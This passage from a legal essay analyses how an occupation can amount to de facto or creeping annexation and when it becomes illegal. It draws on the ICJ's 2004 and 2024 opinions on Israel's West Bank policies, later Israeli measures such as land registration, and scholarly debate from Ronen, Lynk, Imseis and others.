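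The occupying power would have to cooperate, but it could instead choose compliant representatives, or avoid discussing a road by describing it as a security matter. One expert therefore preferred a gradual transfer of authority to a local government, with the occupying power keeping responsibility for security. Nearly all the experts thought that even consent could not make a wholesale transformation of the territory's institutions lawful. Most also wanted an outside monitor, but could not agree whether it should be the United Nations, the ICRC or the States that are parties to the Convention.

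### The answer in the 2024 Opinion

The International Court of Justice held that the passage of time does not "expand the limited and enumerated powers" that humanitarian law gives an occupying power. However long it stays, the occupying power must refrain from acts of sovereignty and administer the territory for the benefit of the local population.

The judges did not mention the Israeli case law there, or say whether an occupying power may build lasting public works. Much of Barak's reasoning is still compatible with what they held. If Article 43 allows the occupying power to secure a city's electricity supply, that authority is the same in the first year and the fortieth. A new power line may be lawful in the fortieth year because the city has grown and its residents' needs have changed.

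Shamgar's statement that time affects the scope of the occupying power's authority is much harder to reconcile with the 2024 Opinion, especially where he applied it to the army's own needs. Barak's example of the new tax is a borderline case. On the International Court's approach, a tax that was unlawful in the first year does not become lawful just because fifteen years have passed. The occupying power would have to show that the residents now need what the tax pays for, and that it always had the authority to impose such a tax.

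## How can territory be annexed without a declaration?

An occupying power may build roads and keep land records because the residents need them. A government that plans to keep the territory needs roads and land records too, and its orders can look just as routine. To tell the two apart, judges have to consider the combined effect of many such orders.

For example, on 2 December 2026 an official of Israel's Civil Administration, which handles civilian matters in the West Bank, announced new boundaries for the "state land" around Negohot, a settlement in the south of the territory. The official did not issue a new declaration, relying instead on a 1982 declaration made under a 1967 military order. The change added 438 dunams (a dunam is 1,000 square metres) and removed 139.5, increasing the total by 21.6 per cent to about 1,682 dunams, according to a Palestinian body quoted in TRT Haber's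 Turkish report *Filistinli kurum, İsrail’in Batı Şeria’nın güneyinde 438 dönüm araziye el koyduğunu açıkladı*. The Palestinian body calls this a seizure of land without any separate procedure, meant to give the settlement's planners a continuous area.

Israel has allocated to settlements almost all the land it has declared state land in Area C, the part of the West Bank under its exclusive administration. An official who corrects a map of state land there can therefore give a settlement more room for houses. The new residents need roads, water, schools and soldiers to guard them, and as Israeli citizens they expect to live under Israeli law. None of these steps involves a claim to sovereignty, but each makes withdrawal harder for the next government.

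### De facto, gradual and creeping annexation

In de jure annexation, the occupying power formally declares sovereignty over the territory, usually by statute. In de facto annexation, it makes no declaration but consolidates its permanent control by creating what the International Court of Justice calls a "fait accompli", or accomplished fact. The Court regards the two as different means of asserting permanent control over occupied territory.

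"Creeping annexation" is de facto annexation that happens slowly, for example through fifty years of planning decisions. The term would not cover a State that annexed a province de facto in a week by moving its border posts. No treaty defines the phrase, and UN bodies have often used other words for the same process. In 1968 the Security Council declared invalid all Israeli measures "which tend to change the legal status of Jerusalem". In 1980 it said the same of measures to change the "physical character, demographic composition, institutional structure or status" of the occupied territories. The General Assembly called on Israel in 2015 to stop the "de facto annexation of land". In 2022 a UN commission of inquiry accused Israel of annexing parts of the West Bank while trying to hide behind "a fiction of temporariness".

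East Jerusalem shows how the categories can overlap. On 28 June 1967, less than three weeks after the Six-Day War, Israel declared that its law, jurisdiction and administration applied there. It did not pass the statute proclaiming the whole city its capital until 1980. A lawyer who required an explicit claim of sovereignty might date the annexation to 1980, although residents had already lived under Israeli law for thirteen years.

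### The wall as an accomplished fact

The legal argument about accomplished facts comes from the International Court of Justice's 2004 Wall Opinion, *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the Occupied Palestinian Territory*. Israel had begun building the wall in the early 2000s, after a rise in violence from the West Bank. Most of it stood on occupied land, and its winding route placed the great majority of the settlements on the Israeli side. Israel gave assurances that the wall was temporary and did not amount to annexation.

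The judges noted the assurance but considered what would happen if the wall stayed. Its route might decide the future border in advance, and Israel might absorb the settlements and their access roads. The judges concluded that the wall and its associated rules had created a fait accompli that "could well become permanent". If it did, it would be "tantamount to de facto annexation", whatever Israel called it.

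This reasoning makes sense because a fait accompli changes where later governments have to start. Engineers could take down a fence within months, but by the time a government orders that, settlers may have bought homes on the Israeli side of it, farmers may have given up the fields they could no longer reach, and negotiators may be discussing exceptions to the line instead of the line itself.

In 2004, the Court warned that the wall would amount to de facto annexation if it became permanent, but left open whether annexation had already occurred. *Another Brick in the Wall?* (Shany and Cohen, 2024) describes this more strongly, saying the Court found that Israel's practices around the wall constituted de facto annexation.

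### The test in the 2024 Opinion

Twenty years later, the International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to Israel's policies as a whole. Annexation presupposes an intention to control the territory permanently, and conduct can reveal that intention, so the Court asked whether Israel's conduct was establishing permanent control.

The judges relied heavily on UN reports to establish the main features of Israel's policies and did not investigate individual incidents. They gave more weight to reports with careful methods, a broad range of sources and independent authors.

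Settlements were central to the evidence. By 2023, about 465,000 settlers lived in some 300 settlements and outposts in the West Bank, and about 230,000 lived in East Jerusalem. Outposts are settlements built in breach of Israeli law, but the Court treated them like other settlements because Israel supplies them with infrastructure and regularly legalises them, as it decided to do with ten in February 2023. In the twelve months to October 2023, Israel advanced or approved about 24,300 homes in existing settlements, including about 9,670 in East Jerusalem. The settler population of the West Bank appeared to be growing much faster than the Palestinian population there or the population of Israel. Under a 2018 Basic Law, one of the statutes that serve as Israel's constitution, the State regards Jewish settlement as "a national value" and must promote it.

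According to the UN commission of inquiry, Israel had also taken more than two million dunams of land in Area C since 1967, over a third of the whole West Bank. Israel bans Palestinian construction in 70 per cent of Area C and severely restricts it in the rest, which leaves Palestinians less than 1 per cent of the area for housing and infrastructure. The Court found that such policies, together with evictions and demolitions, led Palestinians to leave, and that their departure made it easier for Israel to expand the settlements and absorb the land.

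Roads and water pipes connect the settlements to Israel. The roads, which Palestinians can use only in part or not at all, also join the settlements into one area and divide the land around them. In 1982 Israel transferred authority over the West Bank's water to Mekorot, its national water company. According to UN reports, Israel supplies water to settlements first, while Palestinian communities have long and frequent cuts and must buy much of their water from Israel at a high price. Israeli-run quarries in Area C send most of their raw materials to Israel, which had reportedly given no Palestinian company a permit to quarry in the area since 1994.

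Israel also applies different laws to settlers and Palestinians. If a settler and a Palestinian from neighbouring villages commit the same offence, the settler is tried in an Israeli civilian court and the Palestinian in a military court. Settlers also have Israeli health insurance and social benefits. The Court did not accept that this extension of Israeli law was essential for security or orderly government, as Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention requires. It also found that Israel could not use the settlers' needs as a justification, because their transfer into the territory was itself unlawful.

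In East Jerusalem, the evidence of annexation included formal acts. The Basic Law of 1980 bars Israel from handing any authority over the city to a foreign body "whether permanently or for a given period". Israel treats Palestinians who live there without Israeli citizenship as foreigners in its territory. Since 1995 they have had to prove that the city has been their "centre of life" for the past seven years in order to keep their residence permits. Israel revoked more than 14,500 permits between 1967 and early 2018. Israeli citizens can live there without restriction. Israel has expropriated more than a third of East Jerusalem for settlements and zones only 13 per cent for Palestinian construction.

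The Court concluded that these policies, taken together, "amount to annexation of large parts" of the Palestinian territory, notably East Jerusalem and Area C, but it did not map the annexed areas.

### How well does conduct prove intention?

The weakest part of the Court's argument is its use of reversibility. It inferred that Israel meant its infrastructure to last indefinitely from how hard it would be to undo. But most infrastructure is hard to undo. The power line that Israel's Supreme Court allowed for Hebron was also a lasting change, and the city's Palestinian residents needed it. Israel has also reversed settlement before, removing all its settlers from Gaza in 2005. Those settlers were far fewer than the 465,000 in the West Bank, but the withdrawal shows that a government can dismantle settlements if it is willing to accept the political consequences.

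The inference is much stronger when we also consider who benefits. An occupying power that plans to leave could still build a road that lasts fifty years to serve Ramallah, but a road of the same quality to a settlement, on land closed to Palestinian builders, is hard to explain unless the government expects the settlers to stay. Official statements also support the Court's view. Israel's incoming government announced a policy for the "application of sovereignty" over the West Bank in its December 2022 coalition agreement.

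The Court also described its test in two ways, first saying that annexation presupposes intent, but later that measures "such as to bring" the territory under permanent control are acts of annexation, which sounds like a test of effects. An occupying power might then annex land through carelessness, for instance by tolerating outposts it had never planned. A strict test of intent, however, could let a government avoid a finding of annexation by insisting that everything remained open to negotiation. The two tests give much the same result for Israel, because its policies and its officials' statements both point to permanent control, but they could give different results for an occupying power whose control became permanent without a plan.

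### The narrower view of three judges

The *Joint opinion of Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu* (2024) complained that the Court had left the concept of annexation unclear. The Court referred to annexation of large parts of the territory in one place and to "gradual" annexation in another, and it mentioned the distinction between de jure and de facto annexation without fully explaining it. In the judges' view, de facto annexation is implicit annexation: the State controls the land and intends to keep it permanently, but observers have to infer that intention from the situation on the ground. They argued that a court must settle what de facto annexation means before it can properly define "gradual" or "creeping" annexation.

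The judges also found that Israel had annexed less land. They accepted that it had formally annexed East Jerusalem, but in the West Bank they limited annexation to the settlements in Area C. They based this on settlements created after 1995, combined with measures such as the expulsion of Palestinians and the application of Israeli law. In the second Oslo accord, signed that year, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization had agreed not to change the status of the West Bank or Gaza before a final agreement. The judges considered every settlement created after that a breach of the accord.

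The year 1995 is a sensible starting point for counting breaches of the accord, but it is less useful for judging whether Israel intends to keep the settlements. Israel founded some of its largest settlements, such as Ma'ale Adumim east of Jerusalem, in the 1970s. If new houses and the application of Israeli law show that Israel intends to keep a settlement founded in 1998, they show the same for an older settlement that has grown just as much.

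The three judges were nevertheless close to the Court on the facts. They wrote that many of Israel's policies, especially over the past twenty years, make sense only as an attempt to incorporate most of Area C gradually. This suggests a possible definition of creeping annexation, although they did not offer one. A State has annexed land that it already controls permanently, and it is engaged in creeping annexation where it is still working towards permanent control. On this definition, the settlements would already be annexed, and much of the empty land between them would be undergoing creeping annexation.

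The Court's phrase "large parts" seems to cover some of that land too. There is a good case for including it, because banning Palestinian construction gives Israel control over a hillside even before anyone builds there. But the narrower view has the advantage of covering an area that could be drawn on a map. The three judges' larger disagreement with the Court was over whether annexation makes Israel's whole presence unlawful.

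### Israel's reply

Israel did not participate fully in the proceedings but filed a written statement, mainly about whether the International Court of Justice should answer the questions. Shany and Cohen identify Israel's security and its claim to sovereignty as two justifications for its continued presence.

If Israel's claim to sovereignty were correct, it would defeat the charge of annexation, because a State cannot annex its own land. Two participants in the proceedings complained that the General Assembly's question disregarded Israel's "deep historical ties" and valid claims to the territory. The Court replied that nobody had asked it to rule on historical claims and that it had received no information to support them. It added that, in any case, a State may not use force to settle a claim of sovereignty.

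Shany and Cohen find this unconvincing because a State does not occupy its own territory, so title has to be decided before occupation. They are right about the logic. They also regret that Israel argued its claim so briefly, though Julia Sebutinde, the Court's vice-president, did examine it in her dissent. But the Court's last point is a partial answer to their objection, because many States have an old claim to some neighbouring province, and the ban on conquest would mean little if each of them could seize the province first and defend its title afterwards.

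The security and sovereignty justifications also conflict. A government that keeps troops on a hilltop to prevent attacks can say they will leave when the danger passes, but it has no reason to withdraw them if it claims the hilltop as part of its homeland. The claim to sovereignty therefore supports the Court's finding about Israel's intentions. The Court held that security concerns cannot override the ban on acquiring territory by force. Even if those concerns were given more weight, they would explain a checkpoint better than a tax incentive for families who move to a settlement.

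### Measures since the 2024 Opinion

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, came closer to a formal declaration in 2025. On 23 July it voted 71 to 13 for a non-binding motion in favour of applying Israeli sovereignty to the West Bank. On 22 October a bill to do so passed a preliminary reading by 25 votes to 24, but it would need three more readings to become law. Neither vote changed the legal position in the territory, but both are evidence of intention. The July motion is the stronger evidence because a majority of all 120 members supported it.

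Late in 2026, at the start of a new Knesset, Limor Son Har-Melech of the far-right party Otzma Yehudit submitted a bill to annul the Oslo agreements. The bill would also restore Israeli control over the areas that Israel had transferred to Palestinian authorities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Otzma Yehudit MK submits bill to repeal Oslo Accords*. A ministerial committee had postponed a similar bill in May at the request of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, according to UA.News' *Knesset member submits bill to repeal Oslo Accords*. One member's bill is weak evidence of what a State intends, and the postponement suggests that Netanyahu did not want the vote at that time.

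The transfer of powers to civilians has had more practical effect. In December 2022 the Knesset approved an additional minister within the Defence Ministry. The post went to Bezalel Smotrich, the finance minister and a leading advocate of annexation. In 2023 Israel moved powers over land designation, planning and the coordination of demolitions from the army to a civilian administration in that ministry. *How Smotrich turned his West Bank annexation vision into a reality* (Bloemhof, 2026) describes four years in which Smotrich shifted powers to civilian control, legalised outposts, expanded settlements and backed large farming projects. Critics call the result de facto annexation and think later governments may struggle to reverse it.

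An occupying power may employ civilians, so transferring authority to them does not prove annexation by itself. The transfer matters because a military commander may not plan for Israel's own economic or social interests, as Israel's Supreme Court held in Jami'at Iscan, while a minister answers to Israeli voters and has strong reason to consider those interests. When a minister decides where houses may be built in Area C, Israel governs the area much as it governs its own districts.

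In August 2025 an Israeli planning committee also approved about 3,400 homes under a long-delayed plan for E1, an area of open land between East Jerusalem and Ma'ale Adumim. The homes would connect Ma'ale Adumim with Jerusalem and further separate East Jerusalem from the rest of the West Bank. The Court had relied on both effects in 2024, when it described how Israel integrated settlements into its territory and divided the land around them. Smotrich said that it would bury the idea of a Palestinian state, so a court would hardly need to infer the plan's purpose from the map.

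Other measures attracted less attention. In several cases Israel divided or reorganised settlements' jurisdictional areas so that separate settlements with their own municipal administrations could be created, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Study tracks expansion of Israeli settlement jurisdiction*. The Knesset also approved a bill to give settlements tax benefits, which Smotrich described as recognition for residents who live under a security threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset approves tax benefits for West Bank settlements*. Compensating residents for danger is a legitimate aim, but a tax benefit that depends on living in a settlement also rewards people for moving there. The Court had already counted such incentives as evidence that Israel was transferring its population into occupied territory.

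The pace of annexation seems to have increased. Helm (2026), in *How Netanyahu’s government carried out de facto annexation of West Bank*, cites a report that Israel has taken over land "at unprecedented pace". The Israeli organisation Peace Now counted more than 500,000 settlers in the West Bank in 2024, excluding East Jerusalem, alongside about three million Palestinians. According to a Palestinian official body cited in WAFA's *Israel has targeted more than 29,000 dunums through "state land" declarations* (2026), such declarations have affected more than 29,000 dunams since 7 October 2023.

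Netanyahu's opponents, led by the former military chief Gadi Eisenkot, won control of the Knesset in the election of 27 October 2026. They moved quickly against the outgoing government's laws, but the bills described in Karmel's *Knesset advances bills to scrap Netanyahu’s judicial and media overhauls* concern judges, the attorney general and broadcasting, not the West Bank. Netanyahu remained in office as caretaker. At the start of December, Eisenkot still had no coalition, and he had largely agreed with Netanyahu on security policy, according to Khaleej Times' *Israel parliament passes key step to overturn Netanyahu's judicial reform* (2026).

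### The land register

In February 2026 the Israeli cabinet approved resuming land registration in the West Bank, which Israel had frozen in 1968. Officials examine competing claims to each plot and record an owner. About two-thirds of the land has never been formally registered, and the government aims to register large areas as state land for Israeli development, according to The Times of Israel's *Court freezes key step in government’s controversial West Bank land registration process*. TRT Haber, citing the newspaper *Israel Hayom*, describes the goal as gradually annexing 15 per cent of Area C by 2030.

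The Palestinian land authority, which keeps a competing register, says that only 36 per cent of the land is still unregistered or in process, according to figures quoted in the Palestinian outlet Felesteen's *80% من "أملاك الدولة" في الضفة تحت سيطرة إسرائيلية*. Most of the gap between the two estimates corresponds to about 1.76 million dunams that the Palestinian Authority has registered under a programme launched in 2016. According to the same report, Israel's security cabinet decided in May 2025 to treat Palestinian registration in Area C as void. Landowners there may therefore hold a Palestinian title but have to prove their ownership again to Israeli officials.

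There is a serious argument for a land register. Regavim, an Israeli campaign group, points out that the West Bank still relies on parts of Ottoman land law, under which someone who cultivates a plot for ten years can acquire rights to it. JNS's *Hebron-area vineyard sparks legal battle over land rights* reports the group's claim that Palestinians have taken effective control of about 125,000 acres this way. Old law and uncertain ownership cause disputes, and clear titles could help Palestinians who want to sell or build. But the duty to respect local law under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations covers old law too. Regavim also objects that the current rules let Palestinians gain land, but Israel must administer the territory for their benefit.

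Three Israeli civil rights groups, Yesh Din, Bimkom and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, challenged the registration programme in court. They argued that an occupying power may not permanently change the status of the territory, and called the registration "a clear act of annexation". In mid-September 2026 the Jerusalem District Court temporarily froze the tender to hire private contractors for the work. The court gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges accepted the annexation argument.

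Land registration is a strong example of annexation without a declaration because it can be harder to undo than a budget or a planning decision. A new government can cancel a tax benefit at the next vote. Once officials have recorded a hillside as state land and a settlement has built on it, buyers and banks rely on the entry, and the previous owner has to challenge an official title instead of a disputed claim. A register that gave Palestinian owners a fair hearing and protected their titles could be a lawful service to residents, but one that the government set up to find land for settlements would meet the Court's test for annexation, even if every entry were technically correct.

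## How did lawyers argue before 2024 that an occupation can become illegal?

A lawyer could accept that Israel was annexing land in the West Bank and still hold that its army was there lawfully. On this view, the settlements were breaches by a lawful occupying power, which had to stop them but could stay until a peace agreement. Michael Lynk, the UN special rapporteur on the territory, called this the prevailing international approach in a report to the General Assembly (United Nations, 2017). He thought it might have suited the early years of the occupation but had become "wholly inadequate".

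Lynk and the scholars he drew on needed a case in which a State had begun governing a territory lawfully and then lost the right to be there because of its conduct. The closest was South Africa's rule over Namibia.

### South Africa's lost mandate

South Africa took the territory, then called South West Africa, from Germany during the First World War. The League of Nations later gave South Africa a mandate to govern it as a "sacred trust of civilization", for the benefit of the inhabitants and under the League's supervision. When the United Nations replaced the mandates with a trusteeship system, South Africa refused to put the territory under the new system. It introduced apartheid there and increasingly treated the land as its own.

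In October 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate at an end because South Africa had violated its terms, but South Africa stayed. In January 1970 the Security Council declared its continued presence illegal, and six months later it asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences this had for other States.

In its Namibia opinion of June 1971, the Court treated the mandate as a relationship in which South Africa's powers depended on its duties. A party that deliberately and persistently violates its duties destroys the purpose of such a relationship and cannot keep claiming the rights it gives. The League's Covenant had no clause on revoking a mandate, but the judges held that this general principle of law applied anyway. The General Assembly had therefore ended the mandate validly. South Africa had no other right to be in Namibia, so its presence was illegal and it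 had to withdraw.

South Africa lost its mandate because of its misconduct, and losing the mandate made its presence illegal. Similarly, a tenant who wrecks a house can lose the lease, and he is then a trespasser even if he now takes care of the rooms.

Ronen (2008), in *Illegal Occupation and Its Consequences*, connects this reasoning to the law on the use of force. In her account, South Africa became an occupying power only when it lost the mandate, because until then it had controlled the territory under an internationally recognised title. After that, she argues, its troops were using force unlawfully by staying, because the ban on force covers a refusal to leave as well as an invasion, and South Africa did not claim self-defence.

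Ronen finds a similar sequence in Guinea-Bissau, a Portuguese colony in West Africa that declared independence in 1973 while Portugal's army still held parts of it. Although the Portuguese soldiers had not crossed a border, they were now in a foreign country, and the General Assembly soon condemned Portugal's "illegal occupation" of those parts.

The comparison with Israel has an obvious gap, because nobody gave Israel a mandate over the West Bank that the United Nations could revoke. Lynk replies that mandates and occupations are "different branches of the same tree". In both, a foreign State rules a people with a right to self-determination, must not annex their territory, and must govern it for their benefit. These similarities are a good reason to hold an occupying power to a trustee's duties, but they do not explain what right it loses when it breaches those duties.

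Ronen's account is more helpful here. If keeping an army in foreign territory is a continuing use of force, the occupying power needs a continuing justification for it, usually self-defence. Like South Africa's mandate over Namibia, that justification is the legal basis for the State's presence, and the State can lose it. The remaining difference is that two UN organs had announced the end of South Africa's mandate before the Court considered the case.

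The Court's 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean, concerned a colony rather than a mandate. Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. The Court found that the separation had not been based on the free and genuine will of the people concerned, so the decolonisation of Mauritius had never been lawfully completed. Britain's administration of the islands was therefore a continuing wrongful act, which it had to end as rapidly as possible.

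The Chagos opinion showed that a violation of self-determination could by itself make a State's administration of a territory unlawful. It is a weaker precedent for occupation because Britain held the islands as a colonial power and was at fault for the way it had separated them from Mauritius. The case therefore does not show how a lawful presence becomes unlawful over time.

### From unlawful acts to an unlawful regime

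Ben-Naftali, Gross and Michaeli (2005), in *Illegal Occupation*, asked whether the regime of occupation was lawful, whereas most scholars had asked whether particular acts within it were. They based their answer on three principles that they found in the law of occupation:

- The occupying power has no sovereignty over the territory. Sovereignty belongs to the people who live there, because of their right to self-determination.
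- The occupying power manages public order and civil life as a trustee, and the people under occupation are the beneficiaries. Dispossessing and subjugating them violates the trust.
- The occupation is temporary, which means that it may be neither permanent nor indefinite.

The principles depend on one another. A government that expects to keep a territory has a reason to plan it for its own citizens, and if it does so, it is no longer acting as a trustee. If it also decides for itself how long to stay, the residents' sovereignty means little in practice.

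An occupying power that breaks an ordinary rule, such as the rule on paying for requisitioned goods, owes compensation, but the occupation can continue. Ben-Naftali, Gross and Michaeli argue that a breach of these three principles is different because occupation is an exception in international law. Normally States are equal sovereigns and peoples govern themselves, and the three principles keep occupation an exception to that order. Without them, an occupying power could control territory as a conqueror would while still calling itself an occupier. They therefore call Israel's occupation illegal both intrinsically, under the principles of occupation itself, and extrinsically, under the wider legal order that permits occupation only as an exception. In a passage that Lynk quotes, they write that violating any of the basic principles "renders an occupation illegal per se".

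"Illegal Occupation: Framing the Occupied Palestinian Territory" (2005) argues that indefinite occupation is illegal, not only permanent occupation. This is the most original part of its argument. A rule against permanent occupation alone would be easy to evade, since a government can call its control provisional for as long as no agreement exists. Israel, for example, has generally said that negotiations will decide the future of the West Bank. According to the paper, an occupation becomes illegal once the boundaries between temporary and indefinite control, and between occupation and annexation, have become blurred.

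This blurring is useful to an occupying power. The government can treat the territory as part of the country when its own citizens want to build houses there, yet refuse the residents a vote on the grounds that it is only a temporary administrator and they are not its citizens. Gross later warned that conquest could end up "hiding behind an imagined temporality".

The authors also thought that legal argument had helped make the occupation look normal, and Sayed (2014) agrees in *The Fictions of the "Illegal" Occupation in the West Bank and Gaza*. A petition to Israel's Supreme Court might change the conditions for expropriating land or move a section of the wall, which would help some Palestinians. But both sides in such a case argue about how Israel should use its control, and neither the petitioners nor the court questions the control itself.

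### Two objections to the 2005 argument

Ronen doubts that Ben-Naftali, Gross and Michaeli have found a separate ground of illegality. She argues that their three principles protect the sovereignty of the people under occupation, which in modern terms is their right to self-determination. A regime that breaks the principles is therefore violating that right in an especially serious way. She also asks how breaching a fundamental principle differs from breaching many ordinary rules, since a breach of principle usually takes the form of many ordinary breaches.

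Ronen is probably right about where the illegality comes from. Judge Yusuf's later argument had the same weakness, because the bans he relied on came from outside the law of occupation. But she accepts that the three principles may be especially important, since not every violation of self-determination makes an occupation illegal. They help identify the violations that do.

Sayed objects to asking whether the occupation as a whole is legal. He argues that this only moves the uncertainty to another level, because a lawyer must still decide whether the territory is occupied and whether the control is temporary. The 2005 article left out Israel's withdrawal from Gaza that year, a difficult case because the article's test was designed for an army that stays too long and is hard to apply to a State that says it has already left. According to Sayed, Israel kept military control over Gaza but gave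 up responsibility for governing the people there, and it intended this arrangement to be final. He sees the arrangement as a template for the Palestinian cities of the West Bank.

Sayed adds that the question is not politically neutral. Asking it means treating the West Bank and Gaza as a distinct unit that Israel should hand back, which implies a two-state solution. It also leaves out the foreign donors and aid agencies that do much of the work of governing. He even says that describing Israel's rule as an occupation is one of the instruments of that rule.

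Sayed's argument is persuasive as a description of how the territories are governed, but Palestinians would lose legal protections if the category of occupation were given up. The Fourth Geneva Convention's rules on settlers, local laws and local officials protect them because the territory is occupied. A petitioner who agreed with Sayed that the word "occupation" was part of the problem would still need it to invoke those rules in court.

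### Lynk's four tests

Lynk turned the scholars' principles into a test for a UN audience. In his 2017 report an occupying power remains lawful if it does four things:

1. It annexes none of the territory.
2. It treats the occupation as temporary, and tries to end it and return the territory to its people as soon as reasonably possible.
3. It governs in the best interests of the people under occupation, subject only to its army's legitimate security needs.
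4. It acts in good faith, which includes obeying humanitarian and human rights law and any specific directions from the United Nations.

In a shorter version, the European Society of International Law's *Prolonged Occupation or Illegal Occupant?*, Lynk says an occupying power that fails any one of the four could become an illegal occupant.

In his second test, Lynk argues that "the longer the occupation, the greater the justification" the occupying power must give for staying. He allows only a few reasons for delaying withdrawal: to make the territory safe, to let governing institutions and a working economy resume or develop, and to protect the occupying army's own troops.

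These reasons for staying should normally weaken with time. Two years after a war, an occupying power can plausibly say that the territory does not yet have a trained police force. After fifty years, it has to explain why there is still no such force and whether its own restrictions are part of the reason. The test is therefore hardest to meet for a government that justifies staying by citing conditions its own rule has helped to create.

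Lynk supports the idea by noting that modern occupations that broadly respected his principles, including those of Japan, western Germany and Iraq, lasted no more than ten years. This is suggestive, but it does not establish a ten-year limit. In all three cases the occupying powers wanted a new local government to take over and did not want the land for their own citizens, which may be why the occupations were short.

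Lynk applied the tests to Israel and concluded that its occupation had become illegal. He relied on Israel's annexation of East Jerusalem and on the scale of its investment in the settlements, which he took as a sign that it meant to stay. His predecessor John Dugard had suggested in 2007 that the International Court of Justice be asked about a prolonged occupation with features of colonialism and apartheid, fifteen years before the General Assembly adopted its request in 2022.

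The tests are too broad if failing any one of them is enough. The duty of good faith covers every specific rule of humanitarian and human rights law. If that test were taken literally, an army that demolished one family's house as a punishment would lose its right to be anywhere in the territory. Ronen had explained nine years earlier that if any violation were sufficient, an occupation could become illegal when an official broke a rule and lawful again when a superior corrected the mistake. She distinguishes an occupation accompanied by violations from one based on a violation.

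Koutroulis (2012), in *The application of international humanitarian law and international human rights law*, gives a different reason to be cautious about new tests. He argues that humanitarian law applies in full to prolonged occupations, and that lawyers can make the necessary adjustments by interpreting existing rules. If he is right, long occupations do not require special doctrines.

Lynk shares Roberts's wariness of treating prolonged occupation as a separate legal category. But the kind of interpretation Koutroulis describes mainly helps with questions such as whether an occupying power may raise a tax or connect a city to a new power line. It is hard to see how rules that apply regardless of why an army is present could require it to justify its presence more strongly each year. Lynk concedes that the treaties do not specify when an occupying power becomes illegal, and relies on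 their purpose. His rule about justification is easier to defend under the law on the use of force, where a State claiming self-defence must show that its force is still necessary and proportionate.

### Rules from which no State may depart

Ronen argued that an occupation is illegal only if it rests on the violation of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no State may depart, even by agreement. States must also owe the obligation to the whole international community, and its violation must be fundamental to the occupation.

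She derives these conditions from the idea that a territory should have the same status for everyone. A State might occupy an island after promising one other State in a treaty never to do so. If the treaty were the only objection, the occupation would be illegal only for the State that received the promise. The territory's status would also differ between States if each could choose to excuse the breach. Sweden accepted the Soviet annexation of the Baltic States, and Australia accepted Indonesia's annexation of East Timor. When the rule is peremptory, such acceptance cannot make the situation lawful.

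The main rules that meet her conditions are the prohibition on the use of force and the right to self-determination. An occupation may violate either from the first day. It may also begin lawfully and later violate self-determination through the way the occupying power maintains it.

Ronen places these later violations on a scale. It runs from individual acts that do limited harm and are easy to reverse to conduct that rejects the basic premises of occupation. An occupying power can reject those premises by annexing the territory openly, or by admitting that it is an occupier while it annexes land in practice and obstructs a settlement of the conflict. The case for calling the occupation illegal gets stronger as the occupier's acts become harder to undo and do more damage to self-determination.

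The legal scholars Richard Falk and Burns Weston argued in 1991 that breaches of humanitarian law could themselves make an occupation illegal. Ronen counts such breaches only where they also affect self-determination, as when the occupying power takes land for non-military purposes, moves its citizens in or extends its own law to the territory. Arbitrary arrests may be just as serious for the people arrested, but an occupying power can stop making them without ending the occupation.

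Other scholars reached a similar result through the rules on the use of force. Antonio Cassese, an Italian international lawyer, argued that a protracted occupation no longer meets the requirements of self-defence. Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli authority on occupation, wrote that an occupying power that stalls peace efforts in bad faith should be considered an aggressor, whose rule would be "tainted with illegality". Both gave weight to a refusal to negotiate a withdrawal. On their approach, an occupying power whose reasonable offers are repeatedly refused is in a better legal position than one that repeatedly avoids making any.

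Ronen's test is weak in practice because it leaves open who should apply it. She acknowledges that States decide for themselves whether to treat a situation as illegal unless the Security Council imposes a common policy, and that the Council normally avoids ruling on whether a use of force was lawful. UN bodies have also been inconsistent. In a 1975 resolution on the Middle East, the General Assembly invoked principles under which any military occupation, "however temporary", is an act of aggression. But in a 2003 resolution, the Security Council recognised the authority of the United States and Britain as occupying powers in Iraq. Ronen takes the Iraq resolution as confirmation that occupation is not illegal in itself.

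### Imseis and the UN's attention to conduct

Ardi Imseis, a Canadian legal scholar who worked for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees for twelve years, criticised the United Nations more directly. In a 2020 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, he argued that its organs had spent decades documenting how Israel administered the territory but paid little attention to whether its presence there was lawful. They condemned settlements and house demolitions, and called for negotiations to end the occupation.

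Imseis argued that the occupation was illegal because it violated three peremptory norms: the ban on acquiring territory by force, the duty to respect self-determination, and the duty not to impose a regime of alien subjugation, domination and exploitation, including racial discrimination. A State must stop a continuing wrongful act, so his argument implies that it cannot make ending an illegal occupation conditional on negotiating terms with the people under occupation.

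In *Prolonged Occupation* (2023), Imseis accepts the usual humanitarian reason for keeping the law on the use of force separate from the law on conduct, but contends that prolonged occupation lies "at the vanishing point" of the distinction. The basic principles of the law of occupation include that occupation is temporary and that the occupying power does not acquire sovereignty. These principles also give effect to peremptory norms outside that law, so a State that stays in a territory permanently comes into conflict with both bodies of law through the same conduct.

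Imseis applies the argument to the Golan Heights and to Western Sahara, which Morocco had by then occupied for 48 years. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Israel's unlawfully prolonged occupation* (2017) also suggests that its legal framework could cover other occupations that resemble annexation, including those in northern Cyprus and Abkhazia. This wider application matters because a doctrine that fitted only Israel would look like a political judgment.

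The overlap that Imseis describes is real, but lawyers can still keep the distinction, because one act can break two laws that serve different purposes. When an occupying power moves its citizens onto a hill, the law on conduct protects the farmers who use the land, and the law on force determines whether the army still has a lawful reason to be there.

His criticism of the United Nations holds even if the distinction is valid. An organisation that examines only how an occupying power behaves will never consider whether that power may be there at all. After a finding of illegality, negotiators would still have much to settle about how the occupation should end, such as the handover of prisons and the timetable for withdrawing troops, but the occupying power would no longer be entitled to demand concessions in return for ending it.

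### Is occupation only a fact?

Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli specialist in the law of war, rejected this whole line of argument. In his 2009 book on belligerent occupation, he called it a myth that occupation is unlawful in itself or becomes so with time. His school of thought starts from the usual view that the law of occupation regulates an army's conduct, not whether it may be there.

Case law supports this view, as do the treaties. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals who had commanded in the occupied Balkans. Germany had invaded the region in a war of aggression, but the judges held in 1948 that, under international law, an occupier and the population owe each other the same duties whether the occupier is there lawfully or not.

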